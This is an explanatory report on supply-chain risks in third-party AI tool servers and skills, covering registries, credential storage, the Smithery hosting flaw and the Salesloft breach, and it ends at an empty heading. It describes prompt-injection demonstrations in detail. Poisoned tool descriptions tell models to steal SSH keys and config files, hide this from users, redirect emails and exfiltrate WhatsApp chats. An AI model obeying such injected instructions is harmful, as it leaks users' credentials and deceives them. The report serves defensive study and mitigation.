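# Supply-chain risk in third-party AI tool servers: how one compromised registry, host or supplier exposes many users' credentials

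## What AI tool servers are and how they reach the user

An AI tool server is a program that lets an AI application act on an outside system, for example by searching a mailbox or querying a database. Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. Before MCP, connecting M applications to N outside systems could take M × N separate pieces of code (Li, Wu and colleagues, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, 2026). Now each application and each tool implements MCP once, and any application can then use any tool.

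Sharing tool servers saves work but also creates risk. When someone publishes a server for a mail service, strangers run it and give it the credentials to their mail accounts. Most of them never deal with the author, because they get the server through package stores, catalogues, marketplaces and hosting companies. An attacker who breaks into one of these may reach many users' credentials at once, which security engineers call supply-chain risk. The blast radius of a break-in is the set of systems and credentials it puts within reach.

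The number of servers is growing quickly. The official public index of MCP servers grew from 3,510 active entries on April 30, 2026 to 18,966 on July 28, according to *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026). The index includes only some of the available servers. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026), which draws on several marketplaces, reports 124,267 separate projects with public code.

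### One assistant and one mailbox

Suppose a company wants an assistant to answer questions about its support mailbox. The mail provider issues an API key, a long string that lets any program holding it read the mail. The company installs a tool server for email and gives it the key.

The AI application first requests the server's list of tools with a `tools/list` request. For each tool, such as `search_messages`, the server returns a name, a description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a formal list of the inputs it accepts. The application merges this list with those from every other connected server and passes the whole set to the language model.

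An employee asks which customers complained about late deliveries this week. The model reads the tool descriptions, picks `search_messages` and fills in the inputs. The application sends the server a `tools/call` request, and the server uses the key, which the model never needs to see, to query the mail provider. The messages then enter the model's context, which is the text it reads before producing its next output.

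The Model Context Protocol project, which maintains the standard, calls the AI application a "host" and the component inside it that talks to one server a "client". Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi note in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) that developers often call the whole application the client. The distinction makes little difference to supply-chain risk. It matters more who decides that a tool runs. The specification, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them by itself.

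### Who runs the code and who sees the key

A local server runs on the user's machine. The client starts it as a background program and exchanges messages with it without using a network. The Model Context Protocol project warns in its installation guide that a local server has the permissions of the user's account, so it can do anything to the user's files that the user could. The guide also shows that an API key goes in the same configuration file that lists which servers the application should start.

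The author's code reads the mail key, and every package that code pulls in can read it too, even though the key stays on the company's laptop. Other programs on the laptop may also be able to read the configuration file.

A hosted server runs on someone else's machines, and the client reaches it at a network address. One hosted server typically serves many clients. Sometimes the company that runs the server also runs the service it connects to. For example, Sentry, which sells error monitoring, runs the server for its own product. In that case the user is trusting a company that already has the data.

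A hosting platform is a third party that builds and runs tool servers for many authors and users. In 2025, GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked secrets, studied a hosting platform named Smithery. Authors supplied a GitHub repository with their code and a configuration file, and Smithery built and ran the server. When GitGuardian's researchers captured the traffic arriving at one of these servers, they could read a client's API key in the request.

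| Where the email server runs | Who runs the code | Who can get at the mail key |
|---|---|---|
| An employee's laptop (local) | The employee, with their own permissions | The server's code, the packages it pulls in, possibly other programs on the laptop |
| The company's own data center | The company | The server's code, the packages it pulls in, the company's administrators |
| The mail provider's machines | The mail provider | The mail provider, which issued the key |
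| A hosting platform | The platform, from the author's code | The platform, the server's code, the packages it pulls in |

A stolen credential is more useful to an attacker the longer it works. A static key, such as a typical API key, works until someone revokes it, while a short-lived token expires after minutes or hours. MCP's maintainers recommend OAuth, a login scheme in which the mail provider would issue the server a token with limited rights, but GitGuardian found that most servers used static keys.

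### From the author to a running tool

*MCP Registry Supported Package Types*, part of the Model Context Protocol registry's documentation, includes a sample entry for an email server named `io.github.username/email-integration-mcp`. The server's code is version 1.0.0 of an npm package with a matching name. Here is how such a server reaches the support team's laptop, and who could alter it on the way.

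The author keeps the code in a source repository, usually on GitHub. Anyone who has write access, or who steals the login of someone who does, can change the code.

A build, often run by an automated service, then turns the source into an installable package. Anyone who controls the build machine, or the file that configures it, can add code that isn't in the source. A user who reads the whole repository on GitHub may therefore not see all the code that will run. Provenance attestations, which are signed statements of which source and which build produced a package, are meant to address this problem.

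Next, the author uploads the package to a package repository, a store of installable code such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Uploading requires access to the author's account or a publishing token, and anyone with either can release a new version to everybody.

The author also adds the server to a registry, an index that maps a server's name to its package or network address. The official MCP Registry, launched in preview on September 8, 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025), holds no code. It checks that the publisher controls the GitHub account or domain in the server's name and, for npm packages, that the package contains the same server name. The author cannot edit the entry for a published version, but the author, or anyone who takes over the author's account, can publish a new version that points to a different package or address.

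None of this involves anyone looking at the code. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the maintainers leave security scanning to the package repositories and to the marketplaces that copy the registry's data. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, worry that users will mistake a listing for a sign of vetting. The check is weaker still for hosted servers, because the registry does not confirm that the publisher controls the network address in the entry, according to the Model Context Protocol project's guide to remote servers.

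Most users will find the server in a marketplace, which takes entries from a registry and adds search, ratings or its own selection. GitHub runs a marketplace that offers one-click installation in the code editor VS Code. The marketplace's operator can change what its users see and install. A Model Context Protocol proposal on client security describes one-click installations that run commands on the user's machine without displaying them.

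The command for the email server would be `npx -y @username/email-integration-mcp`, where `npx` downloads and runs the package and `-y` approves the installation in advance. The command contains no version number, so what runs depends on which version the package repository supplies that day. A hosted server requires no download, and the user's configuration contains only its network address. The operator can replace the code behind that address at any time without the user installing or approving anything.

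Packages and network addresses are both common ways to offer a server. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers in the official registry in August 2026, with 72,606 version records. Of those records, 73.1% declared a package and 35.9% a network address, so some declared both.

The distribution layer is everything between a tool server's author and its user, and nobody is in charge of it. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) divides an MCP deployment into six layers with different owners, from the model's provider to the registry and supply chain, and maps existing defenses onto them. It found that the defenses were concentrated on the tools themselves and that the supply chain was among the layers with persistent gaps.

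### Ideas from older package ecosystems

The package registries npm and PyPI are much older than MCP, and attackers have targeted them for years. Most of the vocabulary for attacking and defending tool servers comes from those registries.

A dependency is a package that another package needs in order to work. Dependencies have dependencies of their own, so installing one tool server can bring in dozens of packages by authors the user has never heard of. All of that code runs with the server's access, including access to the mail key.

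A version is a label, such as 1.0.0, that an author gives to one release of a package. The label covers only that package's own code, not the libraries it depends on. If version 1.0.0 of the email server accepts any 2.x release of a library, two installs of that version can run different code when a new 2.x release comes out between them.

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to build a second file that matches a modern hash such as SHA-256. A user who has recorded a package's hash can therefore tell whether a later download is the same package, but not whether the package was safe to begin with. The hash also helps only if someone checks it. For one package format, the MCP Registry requires authors to supply a hash but leaves the checking to the client.

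A lock file lists every dependency with its exact version and, in strict forms, its hash, but it only helps if the installer reads it. In *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, Zorz (2026) reports on a server that ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, even though its own release stayed fixed, because the launcher skipped the lock file.

The author of a package can sign it digitally with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this package, but not that the holder is honest or is still the author. According to Kraishan, the MCP ecosystem largely lacks signing, provenance attestation and automated malware review.

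Attackers can get around much of this without breaking any cryptography, for example by giving a package a look-alike name. Errico and colleagues found two packages on PyPI, `slack-mcp-server` and `slack-mcp-server-v2`, when the messaging company Slack had no official server. They do not accuse either package of doing harm, but they note that `pip install slack-mcp-server` looks official and the user gets no hint that it isn't.

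The other way is account takeover, in which the attacker steals the author's login or publishing token and releases a malicious version under the real name. This is worse because the name is correct and the ownership check passes. If the attacker also has the signing key, the signature is valid too. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes several attacks that predate MCP: account takeover, look-alike names, poisoned dependencies, backdoored updates and compromised build pipelines.

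### Two differences from ordinary packages

The attacks are old, and Majeed and colleagues argue that an MCP server is essentially a dependency of the application that uses it. That seems right but incomplete, because MCP servers differ from other dependencies in two ways that justify treating them separately.

**A tool server receives credentials for other systems.** An ordinary library can also steal secrets if it runs on a machine that has some, so the difference is partly one of degree. But a library that formats dates doesn't need a mail key, so an attacker who hijacks it has to search for one. The email server is given the key because it can't work without it, and an attacker who hijacks the server gets the key too. Credentials also accumulate as people connect an assistant to more systems. The servers on the workstation in Zorz's report connected to 11 management systems in a week,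 including the firewall. The person making the connections may not be an engineer. Errico and colleagues point out that linking two systems used to require someone to read the specifications and review the security properties, whereas with MCP an end user can link them alone.

**A tool server's text enters the model's context, where it can act as instructions.** Suppose an attacker adds a sentence to the description of `search_messages`, telling the model to read a certain password file first and include its contents in the search terms. When the employee asks about late deliveries, the model, if it complies, opens the file, perhaps with a tool from a different server, and sends the contents to the email server as search terms. Researchers call this tool poisoning. The harmful part is an English sentence, so a scanner that looks for malicious code may find nothing. Rostamzadeh and colleagues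 stress that the description reaches the model before any tool has run. The messages the server returns also enter the context and can carry instructions in the same way.

A user who had to approve each call might notice a password file among the search terms, but Majeed and colleagues found that only 37.2% of 1,723 applications that use MCP servers wait for approval before a tool runs. MCP does not specify an approval step, so each developer decides whether to include one. Users also cannot check the tool descriptions in the official registry beforehand. The registry's format has no place for tool definitions, and Kraishan found none in the 72,606 version records.

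### Skills

Besides tool servers, strangers now distribute skills to AI agents. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to gain an ability. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. The central file, `SKILL.md`, opens with a name and a short description. The agent loads the instructions when it judges that the skill fits the user's request. Li and colleagues describe a skill for PDF files with instructions to run a bundled script that extracts the text.

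Writing a tool server takes some programming, but a skill can be written without any, and public marketplaces held hundreds of thousands of skills by 2026. The major marketplaces require no security review before publication, according to Li and colleagues. They compare this with ChatGPT Plugins, OpenAI's extension system of 2023 and 2024, in which every plugin was reviewed and ran on its provider's machines. Depending on the agent that loads it, a skill's scripts may run in a sandbox, which isolates them from the rest of the computer, or with all of the user's permissions.

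A malicious instruction is out of place in a tool server's descriptions, which are supposed to describe, but a skill consists entirely of instructions. Li and colleagues see no structural boundary in a skill between data the agent should read and instructions it should follow. They also object that users approve a skill only once, at installation, and that this approval then persists.

Skills are distributed much like software packages. *Skilldex* (2026) describes an installer that fetches them from a community registry for more than 40 agents. The paper's own package manager for skills, also called Skilldex, offers its install command as an MCP tool, so an agent can add skills to itself mid-session without the user typing anything.

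## November 2024 to summer 2025: open publication and keys in plain text

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 with servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems, and invited developers to contribute more. Its own client, Claude Desktop, supported only local servers, so early users typically ran other people's programs on their own machines.

Ecosyste.ms' *Model Context Protocol Servers* preserves the Model Context Protocol project's README file as it stood in December 2024. The README lists several dozen community servers, including one that installs other servers, and notes that they are "untested" and that people use them at their "own risk". Its one-line start commands, such as `npx -y @modelcontextprotocol/server-memory`, don't specify a version, and its sample configuration for the GitHub server has an empty field for an access token. The project now tells users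 always to specify an exact version, and warns that doing so doesn't pin the versions of the package's dependencies.

The index MCP.so listed 714 servers in January 2025 and 16,098 in July, according to *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* by Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro. Anthropic's own list had only 320 servers on March 27, according to the survey *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025). By early July, *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) had collected 67,057 servers from registries that let users submit their own.

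Because so many server authors were unknown, researchers worried most that one of them would be hostile. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) notes that anyone can publish a server on GitHub or npm, and calls for treating malicious servers as a primary threat.

### Instructions hidden in a tool description

The security company Invariant Labs named tool poisoning on April 1, 2025. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrates it with a tool called `add`, which adds two numbers but also accepts a piece of text called `sidenote`. The attack on Cursor, an AI code editor, went as follows:

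1. Cursor connected to the server and put the description of `add` into the model's context. The description told the model to read two files first, `~/.cursor/mcp.json` and the user's private SSH key (a login key for other computers), and to pass their contents as `sidenote`. It also told the model not to mention this, and to talk about the mathematics of addition meanwhile.
2. The user asked for a sum. The model read both files and filled in `sidenote`.
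3. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its confirmation window did not show the full inputs, so the SSH key was out of sight.
4. The user confirmed, and the server received the files.

A compromise could spread furthest through the first file, Cursor's `mcp.json`. It configures all of the user's tool servers and typically contains their keys, so one hostile server could collect the credentials of all the others.

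In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trustworthy email server as well as the malicious one. This time the description of `add` claimed that, for technical reasons, all emails had to go to a certain address, which belonged to the attacker. Cursor then sent every email there, even when the user had named another recipient. This happened without the user having to use `add`, because the model reads both servers' descriptions together. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing.

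Three weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits described the same weakness and called it "line jumping", because a tool's description acts before there is any tool call to refuse. *Jumping the line* (2025) gives an example in which a description contains the false claim that the user's operating system needs a special prefix before every command. The prefix lets anyone on the machine read and change the user's home directory. Claude Desktop followed the instruction when it used other tools.

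Trail of Bits doubted that approval prompts would catch odd-looking commands. People tend to ask an assistant for help with things they don't know well, so they would struggle to spot a harmful addition. Several code editors also let users turn off command approval entirely.

### A server that turns hostile after approval

Reading a server's description before installing it helps only if the description doesn't change later. Invariant Labs used the term "rug pull" for a server that shows a harmless description when the user approves it and a malicious one later. It compared this to PyPI, where an author can attract users with a clean package and then add harmful code.

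Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this on April 7. The user had connected an assistant to a genuine WhatsApp server and to a second server with a tool called `get_fact_of_the_day`. After the user approved the tool, the second server replaced its description with instructions to send every WhatsApp message to the attacker's number, with the user's recent chats attached.

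Two days later, the developer Simon Willison wrote in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (2025) that the instructions also told the model to put a long run of blank space before the stolen chats. Cursor hid its horizontal scrollbars by default, so a user who checked the outgoing message would have seen only its harmless beginning.

Some clients showed users the description at installation but did not report later changes. Invariant Labs proposed that the client record a hash of each description and check it before running the tool. Trail of Bits wanted clients to alert the user whenever a description changed or a new tool appeared. Invariant Labs also released a scanner for poisoned descriptions and rug pulls, announced on April 11 in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025).

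A hash of the description would have exposed the WhatsApp rug pull. It would not expose a server that keeps the same description but changes its code, for example to copy every message it handles. Detecting such a change requires pinning the code too, which users cannot do on a hosted server. Kraishan later studied how servers in the official registry change.

Willison thought rug pulls were preventable but had no answer to the broader problem of prompt injection, in which a model treats an outsider's text as instructions. A stranger could send the user a WhatsApp message asking the assistant to forward all chats, with no malicious server involved. The specification recommended that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and Willison urged developers to treat this as a requirement.

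### The search for hostile authors

These attacks were all demonstrations. In June 2025 the malware-analysis service VirusTotal searched for real ones and reported the results in *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025). It gave each project's code to an AI model and at first asked it to list any vulnerabilities. After a few hundred projects the list was too long to be useful, so VirusTotal asked only for signs of deliberate malice.

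The model flagged 1,408 projects, nearly 8%. When VirusTotal checked some of them by hand, it found demonstrations by security researchers and many tiny examples that lacked basic security. The model had apparently classified these security holes as deliberate. VirusTotal gave no count of confirmed malicious servers, so the 8% is a poor estimate of how many authors were hostile and better evidence that many were careless. VirusTotal still recommended treating tool servers like browser extensions, with signatures, hashes and pinned versions.

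That same month, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) published *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, the first large study of the quality and security of server code. They collected 1,899 open-source servers but analyzed only the 583 with at least ten stars on GitHub, to exclude toy projects. SonarQube, a general tool for finding errors in code, detected vulnerabilities in 42 of the 583 (7.2%), but none in the 61 servers that companies maintained for their own products.

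The most common vulnerability, found in 3.6% of servers, was a credential in the published code. Hasan and colleagues found keys for OpenAI and Gemini, Google Cloud account keys and GitHub tokens. These presumably belonged to the servers' developers rather than their users, but a leaked GitHub token may let an attacker into the developer's build system, and from there into the next release that users install. Half of the servers had at most two contributors, so there were few people to notice a problem.

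The 7.2% looks low next to the 46% of Python packages in which an earlier study found security issues. Hasan and colleagues argue that general tools miss part of the problem because they don't check for poisoned descriptions. They used Invariant Labs' scanner to check for those, which required installing each server and supplying its credentials. They drew a random sample of 83 servers, got the scanner to work on 73 and found possible tool poisoning in four (5.5%). The sample size was chosen for a margin of error of ten percentage points, so the true share could be much lower or higher.

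The scanner read only tool descriptions and missed risks that the researchers noticed while setting up the servers. A server for Apple Notes needed access to the entire disk, and one for the game engine Godot came with automatic approval of sensitive operations. Scanners can also flag vulnerabilities that aren't exploitable. In a later sweep of more than 19,000 projects, Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, judged only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities that AI had identified to be exploitable.

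Hasan and colleagues cite one real theft from this period. In May 2025, three malicious npm packages stole credentials from thousands of Cursor users.

### A flaw in a shared connector

In the first half of 2025 companies began to offer hosted servers, but most clients could still connect only to local ones. The open-source package `mcp-remote` let these clients use hosted servers. The client starts it like a local server, and it relays messages to the hosted server's address. Guides from Cloudflare, the login provider Auth0 and the AI platform Hugging Face used it.

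On July 9, 2025, the security company JFrog disclosed that a hostile server could use `mcp-remote` to run commands on the user's machine. The flaw has the number CVE-2025-6514 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and a severity of 9.6 out of 10. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) explains how the attack works:

1. The user adds the address of a hosted server to the client's configuration, and `mcp-remote` connects to it.
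2. The server replies that the user must log in. `mcp-remote` asks for the address of the login page, as OAuth requires.
3. The hostile server returns a specially written address with a command inside it.
4. `mcp-remote` passes the address to another package, whose job is to open it in a browser. On Windows that package uses PowerShell, a program for running typed commands, and PowerShell runs the attacker's command.

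The attacker could then do whatever the user could. On macOS and Linux, JFrog started programs but had limited control over what they did. Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 had the flaw, and the maintainer fixed it in 0.1.16. On the day of the disclosure, MITRE's official record, *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), listed no exploitation.

This attack still requires a malicious server or a legitimate one that someone has hijacked, although an attacker on the same local network can also alter the server's replies if the connection is unencrypted. The vulnerability was in a package that someone other than the client's developer or the server's author may have written, and it affected everyone who used a vulnerable version. Switching to OAuth would not have helped, because the attack exploited the login step.

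The case also shows that pinning can delay a security fix. A user who had pinned version 0.1.15 kept the flaw until they changed the version number, while one who always fetched the newest code would get the fix automatically. The MCP project's current advice therefore includes updating the pinned version after a security fix.

### Where users kept their keys

An attacker who could read files on a user's machine could often steal API keys without any further access. In April 2025, Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* reported long-lived API keys in plain text, in files whose locations were easy to guess. Claude Desktop kept its server configuration, including any keys, in `claude_desktop_config.json`, which every account and program could read on macOS. The official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab took their credentials from command-line arguments or from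 environment variables, which are values that a program receives when it starts. Users commonly put these arguments and variables in such a configuration file.

Other users typed keys into the chat for the model to pass on. Cursor and Windsurf, another code editor, saved these conversations in logs that anyone on the machine could read. A community server for the design tool Figma saved its token in a file that other accounts could also change under some system settings. An attacker could replace the token with one for their own Figma account, and the victim would unknowingly save confidential designs there.

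Malware can search these places quickly, and automatic backups may copy the files to cloud storage. Trail of Bits recommended using OAuth, which MCP had adopted in March 2025, or the operating system's encrypted password store. But many of the services people wanted to connect did not support OAuth.

Oliveira and Fiser collected the code of 19,402 servers and found that 9,294 (48%) came with a recommendation to put credentials in a `.env` file, a plain text file of settings. The usual alternative was to write them directly into the client's configuration file. Either way, anyone who gets the file gets the keys to several systems.

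Astrix, a company that secures credentials used by software, examined which kinds of credentials servers needed. It gathered 5,205 GitHub projects and used a language model to read their README files (Skverer, 2025, *State of MCP Server Security 2025*). About 30% were not real servers. Of the rest, 88% required credentials, 53% relied on static keys and only 8.5% used OAuth. Servers received 79% of the API keys through environment variables.

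The survey measured what developers told users to do, and it favored projects with many stars. Skverer also suspects that the model often misclassified whether a server needed credentials, which makes the 88% doubtful. For another 26.4% of servers, the model could not identify the type of credential. The comparison between types is probably more reliable. Where the model could identify the type, static keys outnumbered OAuth about six to one. Client logins to servers on the public internet, which the survey did not measure, were still poorly secured a year later. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) found no OAuth on 91.8% of the servers it tested.

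Astrix and Trend Micro published small programs that fetch a key from an encrypted store when the server starts. This keeps the key out of the configuration file, so the `add` tool in Invariant Labs' demonstration could not steal it from there. A hijacked server would still receive the key, and Skverer acknowledges that the key remains as powerful and long-lived as before, a problem that short-lived tokens address.

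## June to October 2025: one hosting flaw that opened over 3,000 servers

Encrypted storage protects a key only while the key stays on the user's machine, and users of hosted servers usually have to send their keys elsewhere. In June 2025, GitGuardian researchers studying servers on the hosting platform Smithery for a different project found that one unchecked build setting let an outsider take control of more than 3,000 of them.

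### From a build setting to a user's key

Smithery built each author's GitHub repository into a Docker image, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. Docker builds an image from a folder of files and a Dockerfile, which lists the commands to carry out on them. The author wrote both the Dockerfile and the configuration file that specified where Smithery would find the Dockerfile and the folder.

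Strangers' commands therefore ran during Smithery's builds as a matter of course. Any service that builds other people's code has to allow this, and its safety depends on what the commands can reach. GitGuardian got from there to a user's key in six steps:

1. The researchers submitted a server of their own. As its build folder, their configuration file named the folder one level above their repository, and Smithery's build system accepted it. Security engineers call this kind of flaw path traversal.
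2. The folder turned out to be the home directory of the account that ran the builds, where that account kept its own settings. Docker received everything in it, and the researchers' recipe sent them a list of the files.
3. The list included Docker's settings file, which can hold login credentials. A second build sent them its contents, including a token for Fly.io, the cloud provider whose machines ran Smithery's servers.
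4. The token was there so that the builder could log in to Fly.io's store of Docker images. The researchers tried it on Fly.io's interface for managing running machines, and it worked there too. Fly.io returned a list of 3,243 apps, most of them hosted tool servers and some of them parts of Smithery's own service.
5. The token also let them run commands on the apps' machines. On one tool server they ran a harmless command that reports which account is in use. It was root, the account with full control of the system.
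6. They recorded the network traffic arriving at a server. One client's request contained an API key for the search service Brave.

In the first step, the researchers could not name the whole disk because the build account needed permission to read every file in the chosen folder. The folder also had to contain their recipe, so they needed one that included their own repository. The nearest such folder also contained the credential.

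The last step worked because of how users passed their keys to the servers. Smithery's documentation page *Session Configuration* explains that the client put its settings, including any API key, into the address it used to connect. The client encoded them in base64, which anyone can convert back to plain text. It sent them again for every session, so an attacker on the server only had to wait for people to use it. Encrypting the connection does not prevent this, because the server has to be able to read what the client sends.

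### Controls that would have broken the chain

The easiest control to add is a path check. Before a build starts, the platform works out which folder the setting really points to and rejects any folder outside the author's repository. This would have stopped the attack at its first step. But the author's commands would still have run on a system with a powerful credential in its home directory, so any other flaw that exposed that directory would have had the same result.

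Isolating builds reduces this second risk. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public framework that grades build systems by how well they resist tampering. Level 3, the highest grade in its *Build* track, requires a platform to prevent builds from influencing one another, even within the same project. Smithery's builder did not meet this requirement, since one author's build could obtain a token that controlled everyone else's servers.

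Level 3 also requires the platform to keep the secret that signs provenance attestations out of reach of the author's commands. The Fly.io token was not a signing secret, so a platform could meet this requirement and still leave such a token within their reach. A safer design builds each image on a throwaway machine that holds no credentials, then has a separate program upload the result.

SLSA's lower levels would not have helped. Level 1 requires provenance, a record of how the software was built, and level 2 also requires the build platform to sign it. A signed attestation for the researchers' server would have correctly recorded that Smithery built it from the researchers' repository.

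The next control is a narrower credential, because a token that could only store images could not have controlled machines. According to GitGuardian, Fly.io used the same type of token for both purposes, and each token's powers depended on the rights of the identity behind it, which made it easy to grant too much. Fly.io's documentation page *Access tokens* describes tokens for a whole organization, for reading only, for a single app, and for one command on one app's machines, but none for image storage alone.

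If Smithery had given each build a token for only the app it was building, the token the researchers stole would have given them control of only their own server. Fly.io recommends using the narrowest token that will do the job and giving it the shortest practical lifetime, although its tokens last 20 years by default. A short lifetime would have helped less here than a narrow scope, because an attacker whose token had expired could have started another build and stolen a new one.

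Separating the platform's customers from one another would have limited the damage from the stolen token. In *Custom private networks*, Fly.io suggests that platforms running customers' untrusted code put each customer on a separate private network or in a separate organization. Private networks stop one customer's machines from connecting to another's, but an administrator can still log in to every machine in the organization, and the stolen token gave that sort of access. Separate organizations would have contained the damage, provided that the builder never held a token for more than one of them.

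A tool server can also expose one customer's data to another without a stolen token. *A Timeline of Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security Breaches* (Maheshwar, 2025) reports that in the same month, the project-management company Asana found a bug in its own tool server that could show one customer's projects and tasks to another. Asana ran both the server and the service behind it, so no third-party host was involved.

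The remedy for the last step, the captured key, lies partly outside the platform, in the kind of credential users hand over. GitGuardian argues that OAuth tokens with limited rights would at least have restricted what a thief could do, and for how long, compared with the static keys most servers used.

Users had no practical way to check any of this. Reading a server's source code, pinning its version and choosing a reputable author would not reveal anything about the credentials on Smithery's build machines. Server authors couldn't check either, and a careful author's server was as exposed as any other.

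### A flaw or a breach

The researchers discovered the path traversal on June 10, 2025. By June 13 they had the whole attack working and reported it to Smithery, which acknowledged the report that day. Smithery replaced the exposed token and deployed a partial fix on June 14, and completed the fix on June 15. GitGuardian published its account on October 15.

The researchers only listed the apps, ran commands as root and captured a client's key. They could have done the same on the other servers, which they estimated would have exposed the secrets of thousands of clients for hundreds of services, but they did not try. They did not report how many servers had active users or how many keys passed through them in a day.

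An attacker could also have hidden instructions for the model in the servers' responses. GitGuardian thought this could lead to anything from leaked data to commands running on the user's own computer, depending on which other tools the user had connected. Even users whose servers needed no key could have been harmed this way.

GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. The security journalist French (2025), in *Smithery.ai fixes path traversal flaw that exposed 3,000 MCP servers*, also reports no sign of an attack. These reports are reassuring but not conclusive, because GitGuardian does not say who searched for traces of earlier intruders, which logs they used, or how long the build system had been accepting outside folders before June 10.

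Other accounts make the event sound worse. Maheshwar lists it as a "Supply-Chain Breach" and dates it to October 2025, four months after Smithery fixed the flaw. The same timeline of breaches includes Invariant Labs' WhatsApp attack, which was also a demonstration. Part of the confusion may come from GitGuardian's own summary, which describes a vulnerability that "compromised thousands of AI servers".

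After a breach, everyone who sent a key to the platform should replace it, because a static key stolen in June still works in October. Replacing Smithery's Fly.io token would have locked an intruder out of the machines but would not have cancelled any users' keys the intruder had already copied. GitGuardian's timeline includes no advice to users to change their keys.

### Counting the keys within reach

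A short formula gives an upper bound on how many keys an attacker could collect from a platform like this. Suppose the attacker controls N servers. Each has k keys stored on it, which the attacker can copy immediately. Each day, u more users per server connect and send a key that the attacker has not seen before. After t days the attacker has at most k + ut keys from each server, so the total is at most:

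N(k + ut)

The figures below are invented, except that 3,000 is roughly the number of apps on Smithery.

| Situation | N | k | u | t | Keys at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hijacked server, three days | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| The whole platform, three days | 3,000 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 18,000 |
| The whole platform, one day | 3,000 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6,000 |
| The whole platform, one day, five stored keys per server | 3,000 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 21,000 |

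An attacker who hijacks a single author's server gets six keys in three days, while one who hijacks the hosting platform gets 18,000 in the same time because the platform runs 3,000 such servers. Narrowly scoped tokens and separation between tenants can limit the exposure to one server.

The real total would be lower than the bound because some servers need no key, some have no users, and one person may send the same key to several servers. Regular users also stop adding to the total once the attacker has their keys, so u would fall over time and the formula would overestimate a long break-in more than a short one. The formula also assumes that the attacker listens on all the servers from the first day.

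The formula understates the danger in one respect, because it counts every key the same. Someone with a stolen search key can run searches at the owner's expense, but a key to a company's source code may lead to further keys, which the formula leaves out.

k may not have been zero for Smithery, because Smithery recommended that users save sensitive keys on the platform in reusable profiles so that they didn't have to put them in the connection address. However, Smithery's *Data Policy* describes the settings that users passed to hosted servers as "ephemeral and not stored". If so, an attacker would have found no users' keys stored on the servers and would have had to intercept them as users sent them.

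That advice is sensible because addresses tend to end up in log files, but it also gathers many users' keys in one place. The Fly.io token gave access to some of Smithery's own infrastructure as well as the tool servers. GitGuardian does not report whether it also gave access to the saved profiles.

Smithery has since taken on more of this work. Smithery's *mcp-vulnerability-scanner* (2026), a server listing from May 2026, advertises that the platform handles OAuth and token refresh for the user. To refresh access, the platform exchanges a longer-lived token for a new short-lived one, so it normally has to keep the longer-lived token. The access tokens expire quickly, which improves on static keys, but k is probably now above zero for servers that use this service. For other servers, Smithery's 2026 documentation still describes a gateway that passes users' keys on unchanged.

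A platform that only passes keys along can limit the loss by detecting an intruder quickly. A platform that stores keys needs a different defense, because an intruder can copy all of them in the first hour.

### August 2025: attackers take stored tokens from Salesloft

Two months after Smithery fixed its flaw, attackers used stored credentials from a single supplier to get into hundreds of companies. The supplier, Salesloft, sells software for sales teams and owned Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to turn visitors into sales leads. Drift was not an MCP server, but it depended on its customers' credentials in much the same way. Customers connected it to other services, most often Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records, and Drift held tokens for those connections. The news site CyberScoop counted 58 outside tools that Drift could connect to (*Salesloft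 Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations*).

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response company, to investigate, and published the findings on its security page, the *Trust Center*. The attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They also used Salesloft's GitHub access tokens to search for further secrets, and copied some from environment variables. They then got into Drift's systems at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.

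From August 8 until at least August 18, the attackers used these tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Salesforce treated the tokens as valid, so the attackers did not need a flaw in Salesforce. Larsen put the number of victims at 700 or more in *Salesloft*, a September news report in The Record. The victims included the security companies Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare.

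The attackers mainly wanted more credentials. Larsen and colleagues saw them search the exported data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for the data-storage service Snowflake. Much of the stolen data was support tickets, where people sometimes paste log files or keys. Cloudflare searched its own stolen data and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. It replaced all of them and saw no suspicious use. The break-in at Salesloft therefore put at risk both its customers and their customers, who may never have heard of Drift.

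### How the response went

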